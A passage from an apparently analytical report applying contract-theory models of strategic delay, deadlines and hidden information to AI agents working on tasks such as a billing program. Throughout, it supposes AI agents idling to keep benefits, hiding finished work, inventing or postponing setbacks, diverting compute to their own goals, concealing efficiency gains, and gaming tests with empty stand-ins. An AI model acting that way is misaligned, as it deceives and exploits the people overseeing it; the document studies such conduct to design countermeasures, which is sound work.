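With *b* = 1 and *r* = 0.1, the threshold is 10. An agent that stands to gain 10 or less from finishing never starts, however valuable the program is to the company. The condition is exact when the first small amount of effort has almost no cost, as with *a*²/2. Otherwise, *w* has to cover that cost as well.

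This is the continuous-time form of the threshold for an agent trained with a reward at every step. That agent had no effort to save, so it either finished at once or never finished. An agent whose payoff falls with effort can also work slowly.

A more patient agent needs a larger payment to start work. With *b* = 1, an agent with a discount rate of 0.2 needs a payment of more than 5, and one with a rate of 0.05 needs more than 20. At a payment of 12, the impatient agent finishes in 0.67 days on average, while the patient one never starts.

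The same equations imply that an agent with a continuation benefit behaves exactly like one without it whose payment is *w* − *b*/*r*. To restore the original speed when *b* = 1, the company would have to raise the payment from 12 to 22. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the program's value. Suppose the program is worth 362, the value at which 12 is the best constant payment for an agent with no benefit. If *b* is 1, the best constant payment is about 21.8, and the agent finishes in 0.70 days instead of 0.69. A company that knows *b* and can adjust the payment therefore loses mainly money rather than time. Long delays occur when someone set the payment without knowing about the benefit, or when the program is worth too little to justify the higher payment. If the program is worth less than *b*/*r*, no payment that would make the agent work is worth offering.

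*Don't Kill the Goose that Lays the Golden Eggs* (Katolnik and Schöndube, 2014) is the closest published work to this extension. In its model, a manager gets private benefits from working on a project. The manager's effort raises the chance of success but shortens the period over which the manager can expect those benefits, so the manager's best choice is to delay, as it is here.

The benefit can also be a daily fee that the client agrees to pay, which enters the equation just as *b* does. Rahmani, Roels and Karmarkar, in *Collaborative Work Dynamics in Projects with Co-Production*, study contracts that combine a fee per period with a bonus at the end, for projects on which client and vendor both work. If the client cannot verify the vendor's effort, a project that starts slowly typically continues until the deadline and achieves little. In their numerical examples, a client who can use only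 one of the two payments often does better with the bonus. The parallel is incomplete because in their model the client decides when to stop, and a higher fee makes it stop earlier, with less of the project done.

### Why the payment should fall over time

Mason and Välimäki show that the company can do better than offering the same payment whenever the agent finishes, as it has so far. A permanent increase in *w* makes finishing more attractive both today and tomorrow, and the two effects nearly cancel. In the example without a continuation benefit, a permanent increase from 12 to 13 raises effort by only 0.06. A bonus of 1 offered only for a moment leaves *W* almost unchanged and raises effort by a full unit while it lasts.

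A payment that falls steadily applies the same idea throughout the project. At every moment the agent earns more by finishing now than later, so it has much less reason to wait. Mason and Välimäki prove that when the agent is no more patient than the principal, the best payment for a principal with full commitment falls over time. The agent's continuation value and effort fall too. The principal never sets a date for dismissing the agent, because the falling payment provides enough incentive by itself.

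Their equations give the size of the gain. The table is again for a program worth 362, with a discount rate of 0.1 for both sides and no continuation benefit. The last column is the program's expected value to the company, discounted to the start and net of what the company pays the agent.

| Arrangement | Payment | Effort | Still open after one day | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant payment, with commitment | 12 | 1.45 | 23% | 327 |
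| Best falling payment, with commitment | about 12, falling below 3 after a day | 5.9, falling to 1.6 | 5% | 344 |
| Constant payment, no commitment | 122 | 4.85 | 1% | 235 |

The falling payment starts at about the same level as the constant one, but it makes the agent work four times as hard at first. By the time the agent's effort drops to the level that the constant payment produces, the program is almost certainly finished.

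Mason and Välimäki's agent delays because waiting really is in its interest, but a falling schedule also helps with procrastinators, who delay because of present bias. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that the best incentives for procrastinators typically punish delay more heavily as time passes.

#### Relative patience

The result depends on which side discounts the future more. If the agent is more patient than the principal, the principal can promise a large reward for success and pay it much later. Suppose the agent's daily discount rate is 0.05 and the company's is 0.1. On the day the agent finishes, a payment of 241 due 60 days later is worth 12 to the agent but costs the company only about 0.60. By promising a larger payment at a later date, the company can make this cost as small as it likes, so hidden effort is no longer a problem. This works only if the agent believes the promise and the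 company can honour it.

If both sides are equally patient, the payment and the agent's effort eventually fall to zero. With an effort cost of *a*²/2, the agent still finishes the project, but Mason and Välimäki show that for some other cost functions effort falls so quickly that the agent may never finish. The principal accepts this possibility because the prospect of a nearly worthless payment later makes the agent work early.

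If the agent is less patient than the principal, its impatience provides part of the incentive to finish. The payment and effort then level off above zero, and the agent is certain to finish eventually.

#### What the principal loses without commitment

A schedule of falling payments is hard for the company to keep to. Suppose the billing program is still unfinished after several weeks, and the agent's scheduled payment is now very small. The company would gain from offering a temporary bonus, because the program is worth far more than the bonus would cost. An agent that expects such bonuses has a reason to wait for them.

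In Mason and Välimäki's model without commitment, the principal sets the payment afresh in each period. An equilibrium here is a pattern of payments and effort that neither side can improve on by changing its own behaviour at any point. In one equilibrium the payment is the same in every period, and Mason and Välimäki show that no other equilibrium is worse for the principal. The last row of the table shows how bad this equilibrium can be for the company. The company keeps wanting to add a little to today's payment, so the agent comes to expect high payments every day, which raises *W*. A further increase stops being worthwhile only when the payment reaches 122.

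Yet the agent in that row finishes sooner than it does under the best constant payment. In this model, the loss of commitment affects what the company pays but does not cause delay, so a principal who cannot keep its word does not always wait longer.

The principal can recover some of the loss if both sides expect a single unscheduled bonus to lead to the costly pattern of high payments. This expectation can support a payment that falls for a while and then stays constant. The arrangement is fragile because after a deviation both sides might prefer to agree on something better. In the published version of the paper, Mason and Välimäki find that the best outcome that survives such renegotiation, in a weak sense, is the best constant payment. In the example, this would return the company to a payment of 12 and a net value of 327.

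#### A falling payment when the agent gains from delay

Without a continuation benefit, the principal can push the agent's continuation value towards zero by steadily reducing the payment for later completion, but a benefit keeps that value from falling below *b*/*r* while the agent can keep the task open. In the example with *b* = 1, an agent due less than 10 stops working and collects its benefit, and cutting the payment further makes things worse.

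Mason and Välimäki's finding that the principal should never dismiss the agent therefore may not hold when *b* is positive. Only ending the task removes the benefit, so a finite deadline has a use that it lacks in their model. Even without a continuation benefit, the finding does not hold for every kind of project. Kim (2025), in *Managing a Project by Splitting it into Pieces*, finds that a principal who can divide a project in two and verify when the first part is complete has to commit to a deadline to limit moral hazard.

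### Delay when the agent dislikes risk

Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka (2026) find in *Optimal Project Management* that hidden effort can slow a project even without a continuation benefit or limited liability. In their model, a project is complete when its measured progress reaches a target. The agent's effort raises progress, while random shocks can raise or lower it. The principal observes progress continuously but cannot tell effort from luck. The agent dislikes risk and can save and borrow, and the contract can require it to pay the principal after poor results.

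To make the agent work, the principal has to tie its income to progress. This exposes the agent to luck as well, and the principal has to compensate it for the risk. Bonatti and colleagues show that the whole effect of hidden effort is equivalent to multiplying the cost of effort by

1 + φησ²*r*

where φ measures how costly effort is, η how strongly the agent dislikes risk, σ² how much luck affects progress, and *r* is the interest rate. In one of their illustrations, φ and σ are 1 while η and *r* are 2, so the multiplier is 5. The principal then plans the project as if it could observe effort but effort cost five times as much. It asks for less effort at every stage and abandons the project sooner when progress is poor.

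Bonatti and colleagues compare two copies of a project that are subject to the same shocks, one with observable effort and one with hidden effort. Whenever the agent completes the copy with hidden effort, the copy with observable effort is already complete. This ranking holds for every possible sequence of shocks, whereas most models of delay yield only a difference in averages. However, projects with hidden effort do not always last longer, because the principal also gives up on them earlier.

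This slowness is not strategic delay as defined above, because under the optimal contract the agent is no better off continuing than leaving, so it gains nothing from extra time. The principal asks for a slower pace because a faster one would mean paying the agent to bear more risk. A long completion time is therefore weak evidence of strategic delay, even when effort is hidden and the agent responds to incentives. The gap disappears as the cost of effort, the agent's dislike of risk or the role of luck approaches zero.

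Bonatti and colleagues' model differs from Mason and Välimäki's in two further ways because the principal can see progress. The agent works harder as it approaches the target, because the reward for the whole project is then close, whereas Mason and Välimäki's agent works less as time passes, because an unfinished project looks the same on the tenth day as on the first. The principal also needs no long-term commitment, since it can pay for progress as it occurs, under a series of short contracts that neither side would gain from changing.

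The number of tests passed could measure progress on the billing program, but only if the agent could not pass tests with something like the empty stand-ins in Sumner's project.

### Costly effort

The smooth decline in the table for different values of *b* depends on the rising cost of effort. Suppose instead that the agent can work at any rate up to 2 per day at no cost. With *b* = 0 and any positive payment, it works at 2 and finishes in half a day on average. Being able to try again tomorrow no longer slows it down, because waiting saves it nothing. With *b* = 1, it still works at 2 if *w* is above 10, and not at all if *w* is below 10.

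The threshold *b*/*r* thus still applies when effort has no disutility, but the agent then works either at full speed or not at all. It is doubtful whether effort has any disutility for an AI agent. If it has none, the model predicts that a benefit from continuing either leaves the agent's speed unchanged or stops it from finishing.

An agent that does not find work tiring may still have something to lose by working. In a 2022 draft of Feng and colleagues' model of setbacks, the contractor gains by diverting the project's operating funds, whereas Mason and Välimäki's agent gains by saving effort. The contractor cannot keep money it spends on the project, so honest work costs the contractor money. An AI agent would be in the same position if it could use the company's computing budget for some other goal. This kind of delay would also be easier to detect in principle, because diverted money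 or computation leaves a trace that low effort does not.

### Verifiable completion

Mason and Välimäki assume that both sides can tell when the project is complete. An agent with *w* above *W* is willing to finish the project, but if the company paid on the agent's word alone, that agent would immediately claim to have finished and do no work.

Imperfect information about quality is less damaging, provided effort affects only speed. Mason and Välimäki consider a recruiter who finds a candidate whose suitability nobody can prove to a third party. If suitability depends only on luck, the principal pays for any candidate and bases its offer on the average value. All the earlier results then hold, with this average in place of the known value. If working harder also improves quality, the principal has to set the payment with both speed and quality in mind. Mason and Välimäki leave that case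 for later work.

Rewarding speed can also lead the agent to take risks. In an extension of their model, Bonatti and colleagues let the agent secretly choose a faster method that is more likely to wreck the project. An agent paid for progress is tempted by this method, and the more effort the principal wants, the more heavily it has to penalise a breakdown to keep the agent from using it. Their optimal contract allows the risky method while the project is far from its target. Under some additional assumptions, the contract switches to the safe method once progress passes a certain point, and rewards for progress and effort are both lower just after the switch. Some slowness near the end of a project may therefore be needed for safety, and a company whose tests miss serious faults would have good reason to accept it.

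### Limited liability

Without limited liability, the company could sell the billing program to the agent, which would then gain the full 362 by finishing. In the example, the agent would finish in about three hours on average, whether *b* is 0 or 1, and would be willing to pay up to about 354. A continuation benefit of 1 per day has little effect because the agent loses more than 30 for each day it waits.

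The company could also impose a weaker form of liability by charging the agent a fee of *b* for each day the task stays open, which would exactly cancel the benefit. Bonatti and colleagues' contract can similarly leave the agent owing money at the end of a badly run project. Businesses use such arrangements with contractors who have money to lose, but an agent with no assets can neither pay a daily fee nor buy the project.

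## Concealed completion, false setbacks and uncertain scope

In Mason and Välimäki's model, the agent can hide only how hard it works. On many projects, the agent also knows more than the principal about the state of the work. It may know that the program is already finished, that a fault has sent the work back to the start, or that further work will bring no improvement. It can then gain time by keeping quiet or making a false report, so the contract has to give it a reason to report truthfully as well as to work.

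### Hiding a finished result

An agent can hide that it has finished a billing program, but it cannot pass off an unfinished one as complete if the company's tests are good enough. *Strategic Delay in R&D Projects* (Schulte and Verbeck, 2021) builds a two-period model on this asymmetry. The agent may succeed in the first period, in the second or never. In each period it chooses its effort, which equals its chance of success, and each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the one before. Only the agent observes a success, but it can prove one. After a first-period success, it can report at once or wait and present the result as a second-period success, and the principal cannot prove that it waited.

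The contract sets a payment *w*₁ for a success reported in the first period, *w*₂ for one reported in the second, and a third payment, which may be negative, if the agent reports no success at all. If δ (delta) is the present value of one unit paid a period later, the agent reports an early success promptly only if

*w*₁ ≥ δ*w*₂

This is the truth-telling constraint. Schulte and Verbeck's agent has no continuation benefit and waits only when the later payment is worth more. If the agent also gained *b* from keeping the task open for the second period, the early payment would have to be at least δ(*w*₂ + *b*).

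The principal also needs these payments to induce the right amount of effort, and the two purposes can conflict. Let *Y*₁ be the value to the principal of an early success and *Y*₂ the value of a late one. Schulte and Verbeck show that the payments that induce the best effort also satisfy the truth-telling constraint whenever *Y*₁ ≥ δ*Y*₂. The principal then loses nothing from the agent's ability to hide a finished project. The billing program probably meets this condition, since a company that receives it early can start using it early. A research result might not, if its main benefit is the attention it attracts on publication and publishing later would attract more.

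Suppose an early success is worth 60, a late one 80 and failure nothing, that δ is 0.9, and that effort costs 50 times the square of the chance of success. A principal who could control effort directly would choose a 31 per cent chance of success in the first period and, if that failed, an 80 per cent chance in the second. But under the payments that would normally induce this effort, the agent gains 12 more by hiding an early success than by reporting it. It would therefore choose a 43 per cent chance of early success and hide the success if it came.

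Tolerating concealed completion is never the principal's best option. The principal can raise the early payment to δ*w*₂, which is what the agent expects to get by waiting. The agent then works as hard as before and is no better off, but the principal has the result a period sooner.

Under the best contract of this kind, the two payments have the same present value and the agent reports at once. But the principal can no longer set the incentives for the two periods separately. In the example, the principal would prefer a weak incentive early and a strong one late, and the best compromise produces a 42 per cent chance of success in the first period and 75 per cent in the second. The contract prevents strategic delay, but the agent works too hard at first and too little later. Someone who looked only at the finishing times would see more early successes than if the principal had done the work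 itself, and would have no reason to suspect a problem.

If an early success is worth little enough (less than about 50 in the example), the principal does better to keep the agent from starting until the second period. This works only if the principal can withhold the tools the agent needs, because an agent that expects the contract would otherwise start early to spread out its effort.

Schulte and Verbeck also consider ways to avoid the problem:

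- A second agent working on the same project makes truth-telling easier to achieve, because an agent that waits has less to gain from a second period in which its rival is also at work. Fining an agent that reports failure when its rival reports success adds nothing, because the principal then has to raise the reward for success to match.
- The principal can check some reports of failure and fine an agent that has hidden a success. The larger the fine, the fewer checks it needs.
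- The contract can prescribe a different method for each period, so that the result itself shows when the agent found it. For the billing program, a dated record of every version would serve the same purpose, provided the agent could not alter it.

Limited liability rules out both the fines and the main contract, which in the example requires the agent to pay the principal about 38 if it never succeeds. Schulte and Verbeck warn that limits on payments are likely to interact with strategic delay. Their finding that hidden completion is often harmless therefore applies mainly to agents with assets.

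#### Discoveries the agent would rather keep quiet

An agent may also happen to discover something that would help the principal but make the agent worse off. Suppose an AI agent produces a company's nightly reports and can use part of its generous computing budget for a goal of its own. It finds a way to produce the reports with a tenth of the computation. If it tells the company, it loses most of the budget.

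Curello and Sinander (2020), in *Screening for Breakthroughs*, analyse situations in which an agent can conceal a breakthrough. The breakthrough occurs at a random time that does not depend on the agent's effort. The agent can prove that it has occurred, and the principal cannot use it until the agent discloses it. Their examples include managers who conceal that a team member is ready for a job elsewhere in the organisation, and unemployed workers who conceal a job offer.

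The principal can fully commit to a contract that sets how well off the agent is before and after disclosure. Curello and Sinander show that in the best contracts the agent is always indifferent between disclosing a breakthrough now and doing so later. The value of staying silent therefore determines the reward for disclosure. Suppose an agent receives a benefit of 5 per day for six days and 1 per day after that for as long as it discloses nothing, with a discount rate of 0.1 per day. Silence is worth about 28 to the agent at the start, 20 after three days, and 10 once six days have passed, and the principal must offer the same amounts for disclosure. Cutting the benefit after six days therefore lowers the reward needed on all the earlier days too.

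The cut also has a drawback, because the generous budget suits the company best until the breakthrough arrives. If each unit of benefit taken from the agent reduces the company's payoff by the same amount, which Curello and Sinander call the affine case, a simple deadline is best. The agent gets the full benefit until a set date and a fixed low one afterwards. A high benefit followed by a low one can be worth as much to the agent at the start as a steady intermediate benefit, but it leaves the agent less to gain from staying silent later.

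If each further cut in the benefit harms the company more than the last, the company may do better to reduce the benefit gradually. Curello and Sinander apply this to unemployment insurance. Germany and France pay a generous benefit until a deadline and a low one afterwards, while Italy tapers its payments. A sudden drop is roughly optimal if the value workers place on extra consumption falls only slowly as they consume more, or if tax revenue matters relatively little for welfare. Otherwise, they suggest that tapering could bring substantial gains.

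The deadline in this model only reduces what the agent gains by keeping quiet. It does not end the task or make anyone work harder.

### Progress that only the agent can see

While the billing program is unfinished, the company may have to rely on the agent's progress reports. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a 2006 survey in which 86 per cent of software practitioners had encountered false reports, most often in estimates and status updates. They ask whether a principal can make any use of progress reports it cannot check.

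They start with a project that has only one stage. The agent either works, at a completion rate of λ (lambda), or diverts the project's funds and gains φ per day while nothing gets done. Unlike the continuation benefit *b*, φ is available only when the agent is not working. The agent has limited liability, and neither side discounts the future. If the project is worth Π and costs *c* per day to run, the best contract ends it after

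*T* = (1/λ) ln((λΠ − *c*)/φ)

Suppose the billing program is worth 362, costs 10 per day to run and has a completion rate of 0.5 per day, and the agent can divert 8.5 per day. The best deadline is then six days. The payment for completion starts at 68 and falls each day by the 8.5 the agent could have diverted, to 17 on the last day. Each extra day before the deadline makes completion more likely but raises the agent's expected pay by 8.5. If the agent could divert only half as much, the best deadline would be about 7.4 days, and if it could divert nothing, the company would never end an unfinished project. The deadline serves a purpose here that it doesn't serve in Mason and Välimäki's model, because the agent's private gain stops only when funding ends.

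#### Soft deadlines and probation

Suppose the work has two stages, such as redesigning the database and then rewriting the program around it. Only the agent knows when the first stage is complete, and it cannot prove it. A single fixed deadline no longer works well. If an agent completes each stage at a rate of 0.5 per day and both stages are still open, it has a 9 per cent chance of finishing with one day left and under 3 per cent with half a day left. Halving the time cuts the chance of success by more than two thirds, but it cuts the money the agent can divert only by half. An agent still on the first stage therefore stops working at some point and diverts funds until the deadline.

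The company would like to dismiss an agent that has not completed the first stage by then. If it announced this policy, an agent without progress would claim to have made some and divert funds for the remaining time. The company could instead pay the agent to admit its lack of progress, giving it as much as it could have diverted. This produces honest reports and saves some running costs, but it ends the project.

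Green and Taylor's best contract lets the project run a little longer. The company guarantees funding until a soft deadline and then asks whether the first stage is complete. An agent that answers "yes" gets a short hard deadline to finish the project. An agent that answers "no" goes on probation, during which the company may end the project at random, with a constant chance per unit of time. If the agent reports progress during probation, it gets the same short hard deadline, starting that day.

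The company sets the chance of termination so that the agent gains nothing from a false report. If the hard deadline is two days, the company ends a project whose agent reports no progress at a rate of 0.5 per day, so this probation lasts two days on average. An agent that has made no progress and intends to divert funds can therefore expect to do so for two days whether or not it reports progress. An agent that has completed the first stage does better with a guaranteed two days, in which it would finish in 63 per cent of cases, than on probation, when it would finish in only 50 per cent.

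Random termination has a second advantage when neither stage is complete and little time is left. The chance of finishing both stages rises more than proportionally with the time available, so a gamble between stopping immediately and getting a longer period produces more finished projects than a guaranteed short period. This gives an agent that has made no progress a reason to keep working.

Under this contract, the company needs no progress reports before the soft deadline. Green and Taylor also find that the company benefits from making reports slightly burdensome to submit, for instance by requiring paperwork. The company does worse if it keeps the agent from seeing its own progress. Green and Taylor know of no funder that openly ends projects at random, but they note that funders are often vague about what happens when a progress report is late, and this vagueness may have a similar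 effect.

A company could rely less on such reports by splitting the project into parts that it can test, but Kim points out that this reduces flexibility, since the agent can no longer work on the whole project directly.

### Setbacks that are false or late

Progress is never lost in Green and Taylor's model, but setbacks can undo it in Feng and colleagues' model. The contractor in the latter can also use false or late reports of setbacks to hide the diversion of funds.

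Suppose the billing program needs three uninterrupted days of work. Setbacks occur at a rate of 0.2 per day, and each sends the work back to the start, so an agent that always works needs about 4.1 days on average. If a setback occurs at the end of the second day, the agent could divert funds for half a day before reporting it, and the company would see only a setback reported after two and a half days.

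To prevent this, the contract has to reduce the agent's expected gain by at least φ for each day between setbacks, because the agent could have diverted that much each day. Feng and colleagues call this the No-Postponed-Setbacks condition. They prove that a contract that only just satisfies it also removes any gain from inventing setbacks.

The contract that does this is a time budget. The company sets an initial number of days, and when the agent delivers the program, pays it

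φ × (days left in the budget + average duration of a project started from scratch)

With a budget of six days and φ again at 8.5, the agent earns about 60 if it delivers after three days and about 35 if it delivers after six. A setback with at least three days left does not change the deadline. After a setback with fewer than three days left, the agent can no longer finish in time, so the company either cancels the project or extends the remaining time to three days. The probability of an extension is the number of days left divided by three. With two days left, that probability is two thirds, so the agent's expected remaining time is still two days and it gains no time on average by reporting the setback.

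The company has to decide at random whether to extend or cancel the project after a late setback. If the deadline were certain, an agent with a late setback would know that it could not finish and would divert funds for the remaining days. If the company always granted an extension, the agent could keep reporting setbacks forever. The company must also be able to commit to the random decision, because after a late setback it would rather extend the project than cancel it.

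Even when an agent always works and reports honestly, repeated extensions mean that a project can run far past its original schedule and still end in cancellation. With such an agent and an initial budget of three days, the example project lasts three days on average and succeeds in 73 per cent of cases, but there is no limit on how long it may last.

Feng and colleagues mention a case-management system that the FBI cancelled in 2005 after spending 170 million dollars. Robert Mueller, then the FBI's director, partly blamed the contract, which covered the contractor's costs and added an award fee. In an earlier version of their paper, Feng and colleagues observe that the best contract in their model takes this form. The model shows that a failed project and a contract of this type are not enough to conclude that the FBI's contractor worked dishonestly, though it does not establish that the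 contractor worked honestly.

In this model, setbacks are discoveries the agent makes while working properly. If shirking caused them instead, a hard three-day deadline and a fixed payment would solve the problem. The right deadline for an AI agent therefore depends partly on whether its setbacks come from the task or from how it chooses to work.

### Projects the principal might want to stop

So far, both sides have known that the project is worth finishing. If that is uncertain, an agent that benefits from the funding may want to continue after the principal would prefer to stop. The length of the funding then depends on what the agent reveals about the work.

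In *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade*, Senkov (2022) lets the agent set the terms of reporting, a power the principal usually holds. His main example of an agent is a start-up, such as one building a quantum computer, that has more expertise than its investor. The project has two stages, and the investor profits only if the project is completed before a final date. At the start, neither side knows whether it will succeed in time. The agent gains from every day of funding, and the investor can stop paying at any moment. Before work begins, the agent commits to a schedule of reports, for example in the investment contract.

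If the investor learns that the project is complete, it can stop paying and collect the profit. It can also stop if it learns that the first stage is still unfinished, because success in time has become unlikely. Both kinds of news shorten the funding, so the agent promises to disclose no more than it needs to. It prefers to promise good news, because the investor will pay for longer if it expects a profit than if it only expects to cut its losses.

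The table applies Senkov's model to a billing program worth 362, with two stages, each with a completion rate of 0.5 per day, and a final date six days away.

| Daily cost to the company | What the agent promises to report |
|---|---|
| Up to 27 | Nothing, because the company will pay for all six days anyway |
| 27 to 83 | Completion, but with a delay |
| 83 to 88 | Completion at once, and on a fixed interim date, whether the first stage is complete |
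| Above 88 | Nothing, because the company would not fund the project even with full information |

In the second row, the delayed report is strategic delay that the company has agreed to in advance. Senkov suggests that an agent could justify the delay by saying it needs time to recheck its data. The company could find it hard to tell such a delay from useful checking.

In the third row, the agent proposes the interim deadline, even though it wants the funding to last. It does so only because the company would otherwise refuse to start, and it sets the deadline as late as the company will accept. A proposed milestone can therefore indicate a doubtful project rather than an agent eager to finish. The provider of an AI agent is in a similar position if the provider decides in advance what the agent will show clients about its progress.

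#### Madsen's consultant

In Madsen's work, the principal again designs the contract, but a project that starts well eventually stops being worth its cost, and only an expert can tell when. He explained the problem to MBA students with an invented example, according to an account published by the Becker Friedman Institute. A firm hires a consultant to find ways to cut its costs. At the start, neither side knows how many savings exist. The consultant will recognise when there are none left to find, but it charges by the hour and so gains from continuing.

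Madsen calculated what the project is worth to the firm under four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Net present value to the firm |
|---|---|
| No incentive contract | $1.5 million |
| Completion bonus alone | −$2.2 million |
| Completion bonus and deadline | $1.5 million |
| Completion bonus, and a deadline that major improvements reset | $1.8 million |

Without an incentive contract, the firm watches the results and ends the project when they haven't improved for long enough. The consultant's concern for its reputation limits how far it stretches the work, but the firm may still stop just before a large saving or keep paying fees for months after the last one.

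A completion bonus removes the consultant's reason to hide that the savings have run out. The firm promises to pay the consultant 5.9 million dollars whenever the project ends, a sum Madsen chose because it makes the consultant indifferent to the project's end. The bonus has to be this large because, without a deadline, a consultant who stayed silent could hope to go on collecting fees for a very long time. The firm now stops the project at the right moment, but the firm's net value is 3.7 million dollars lower than if it had offered no incentives.

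A deadline reduces the bonus needed to get a consultant to report that the work is finished. If the project will end on a set date anyway, a consultant that stays silent can gain only the fees up to that date, so the bonus needs to cover only the remaining months and shrinks as the deadline approaches. Suppose the consultant earns 100,000 dollars a month from staying on. If it reports with five months left, a bonus of 500,000 dollars leaves it no worse off than keeping quiet would, and with one month left, 100,000 dollars is enough.

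This brings the value back to 1.5 million dollars but no higher, because the deadline also ends projects that are still producing savings. The firm cannot simply extend a project that is going well, because a consultant that expected an extension would gain more by staying silent than the bonus pays, and would stop reporting honestly.

Madsen's solution is to make extensions depend on results. The firm sets a horizon of 20 months and restarts it whenever the consultant delivers a major improvement, so a productive project can continue well past the original date. A consultant that has run out of ideas cannot gain an extension by hiding that fact, and if it speaks up, the bonus pays it for the remaining months. The value rises to 1.8 million dollars, 20 per cent more than without a contract, although Madsen noted that the firm must also bear the cost of designing such a contract.

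Curello and Sinander explain why the firm needs some evidence of its own. The consultant in Madsen's model wants the project to end later whether or not the savings have run out. It would therefore choose the same contract in both cases, so the firm cannot learn what the consultant knows by offering a choice of contracts. Improvements provide an imperfect signal, since they are more likely while the project is still productive.

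The formal model in *Designing Deadlines* (Madsen, 2022) likewise combines a deadline with incentive payments that decline as the deadline approaches. When the firm can learn from the project's output, the best deadline is hard at the outset and becomes softer as performance declines, so results affect the end date most when the project is already doing badly. In his thesis, *Optimal project termination with an informed agent* (2016), Madsen found that the best contract sometimes ends a project too early but never too late. The payments make the expert willing to report as soon as the project is exhausted, and the firm accepts some premature endings to keep those payments down.

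A company could use a similar contract if it asked an AI agent to keep making the billing program faster. The agent may know before the company does that no worthwhile gains remain, and the company could set a new deadline after each large, measured gain in speed. It would have to prevent the agent from storing up improvements, because an agent that released one shortly before each deadline could keep the project going long after finding the last one.

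## When a stricter deadline reduces delay

The deadlines in the models of hidden information mainly limit what an agent can gain by keeping quiet. A hard deadline can also change the day on which an agent starts to work, even if it has nothing to hide except its effort. Whether a stricter deadline helps the company depends on which of three quantities the company looks at:

- idle time, meaning the days on which the agent could work on the task but does not
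- the average completion date of the tasks that the agent finishes
- the probability that the agent finishes before the deadline.

A stricter deadline can make the average completion date earlier without reducing idle time at all, because it cuts off slow attempts and so excludes them from the average.

### An agent that waits before it starts

This example is a new calculation, not a published result. It keeps the continuation benefit from the earlier extension of Mason and Välimäki's model but simplifies the rest. The agent either works on the billing program or idles, and does not discount the future. Working lowers its payoff by *c* per day and completes the task at a rate of λ per day. The agent gains *b* per day while the task is open, whether or not it works, and *w* when it finishes. The company will end the task on a fixed date, and the agent believes this.

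The agent's best plan is easiest to find by starting at the deadline and moving backwards. Just before the deadline, the continuation value *W* is close to zero, because the benefit is about to stop anyway. Finishing then gains the agent almost the whole of *w*. Earlier on, *W* is higher, since more days of benefit and more chances to finish lie ahead, and finishing gains the agent only *w* − *W*. It works if this gain, multiplied by the completion rate, covers the cost of the work:

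λ(*w* − *W*) ≥ *c*

This is the same as requiring *W* to be no higher than *k*, where

*k* = *w* − *c*/λ

On average an agent that works without interruption pays *c*/λ before it finishes, so *k* is its net gain from seeing the task through. Let *s* be the number of days left. While the agent works, its continuation value grows with *s* according to

d*W*/d*s* = *b* + λ(*k* − *W*)

Since *W* is zero at the deadline, the solution is

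*W*(*s*) = (*k* + *b*/λ)(1 − e^(−λ*s*))

and this reaches *k* when the number of days left is

*s*\* = (1/λ) ln(1 + λ*k*/*b*)

The agent idles while more than *s*\* days remain, then works until it finishes or the company stops it. If the deadline allows at least *s*\* days, the agent finishes with probability λ*k*/(λ*k* + *b*).

Suppose λ is 0.5, *c* is 0.2, *w* is 2.4 and *b* is 0.25. Then *k* is 2, *s*\* is 3.2 days, and the agent finishes in 80 per cent of cases. The last column of the table shows an agent that always works and has the same completion rate.

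| Deadline | Idle time | Average completion date, if finished | Probability of completion | Probability if the agent always worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 | day 0.5 | 39% | 39% |
| 2 days | 0 | day 0.8 | 63% | 63% |
| 3.2 days | 0 | day 1.2 | 80% | 80% |
| 6 days | 2.8 days | day 4.0 | 80% | 95% |
| 10 days | 6.8 days | day 8.0 | 80% | 99% |

Moving the deadline from 3.2 days to 10 adds 6.8 idle days and does not raise the probability of completion. The agent would also idle through any extension beyond ten days, so a company that finds one program in five unfinished by then would be wrong to conclude that the agent needs more time. An agent that always worked would hardly ever need more than ten days.

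Shortening the deadline from ten days to 3.2 removes all of the delay without lowering the probability of completion. Shortening it further, to two days, removes no more delay and lowers that probability from 80 to 63 per cent. The average completion date still improves, from day 1.2 to day 0.8, because the slower successes drop out of the average, as they would for an agent that never idled. The company can avoid mistaking this for faster work by counting the share of all tasks finished by a fixed day. By the end of the second day, that share is 63 per cent under both the two-day and the 3.2-day deadlines, and zero under the two longer ones.

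In this example, the company's best deadline is exactly *s*\* if each open day costs the company something and the program is worth more than the cost of paying the agent and waiting for it to work. To set this deadline, the company would have to know the agent's benefit, costs and speed. A deadline one day too long adds one idle day, while a deadline one day too short lowers the probability of completion to 67 per cent. The short deadline is the worse mistake unless a day of delay costs the company more than about a tenth of what the program is worth to it after paying the agent.

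Without a deadline, this agent would never start. The earlier condition for work, *w* > *b*/*r*, implies the same result because *b*/*r* grows without limit as the discount rate approaches zero.

The example also assumes that the company knows immediately when the program is finished. An agent that could hide that it had finished would lose nothing by working early, because it would keep its benefit until it reported. It would start on the first day, finish within ten days in 99 per cent of cases, and hand the program over on the tenth. Cutting the deadline to six days would bring delivery forward by four days and lower the probability of completion only from 99 to 95 per cent.

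### The size of the benefit and the payment

In the next table, *b* and *w* vary while the agent's speed and cost stay the same. The probabilities hold for any deadline of at least *s*\* days.

| Benefit per day (*b*) | Completion payment (*w*) | Days of work before the deadline (*s*\*) | Probability of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 95% |
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 91% |
| 0.25 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 80% |
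| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 67% |
| 1 | 2.4 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 89% |
| 0.25 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 94% |

A larger benefit makes the agent start later, so the company needs a shorter deadline to prevent idling. But no deadline can restore the probability of completion lost to the larger benefit. With *b* at 1, the agent finishes at most half the time, whatever the deadline. The company can do better only by raising the payment or reducing the benefit, and raising the payment becomes expensive. With *b* at 0.25, the company would have to pay 9.9 instead of 2.4 to raise the probability from 80 to 95 per cent. Reducing *b* to about 0.05 would have the same effect.

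As *b* approaches zero, *s*\* grows without limit. An agent with no benefit from continuing works from the first day under any deadline, so a stricter one can only lower its chance of finishing. An agent whose payment is no more than *c*/λ, here 0.4, never works, because finishing is not worth the effort. A stricter deadline therefore reduces idle time only if the agent benefits from continuing, finishing is worth the effort, and the current deadline is more than *s*\* days away.

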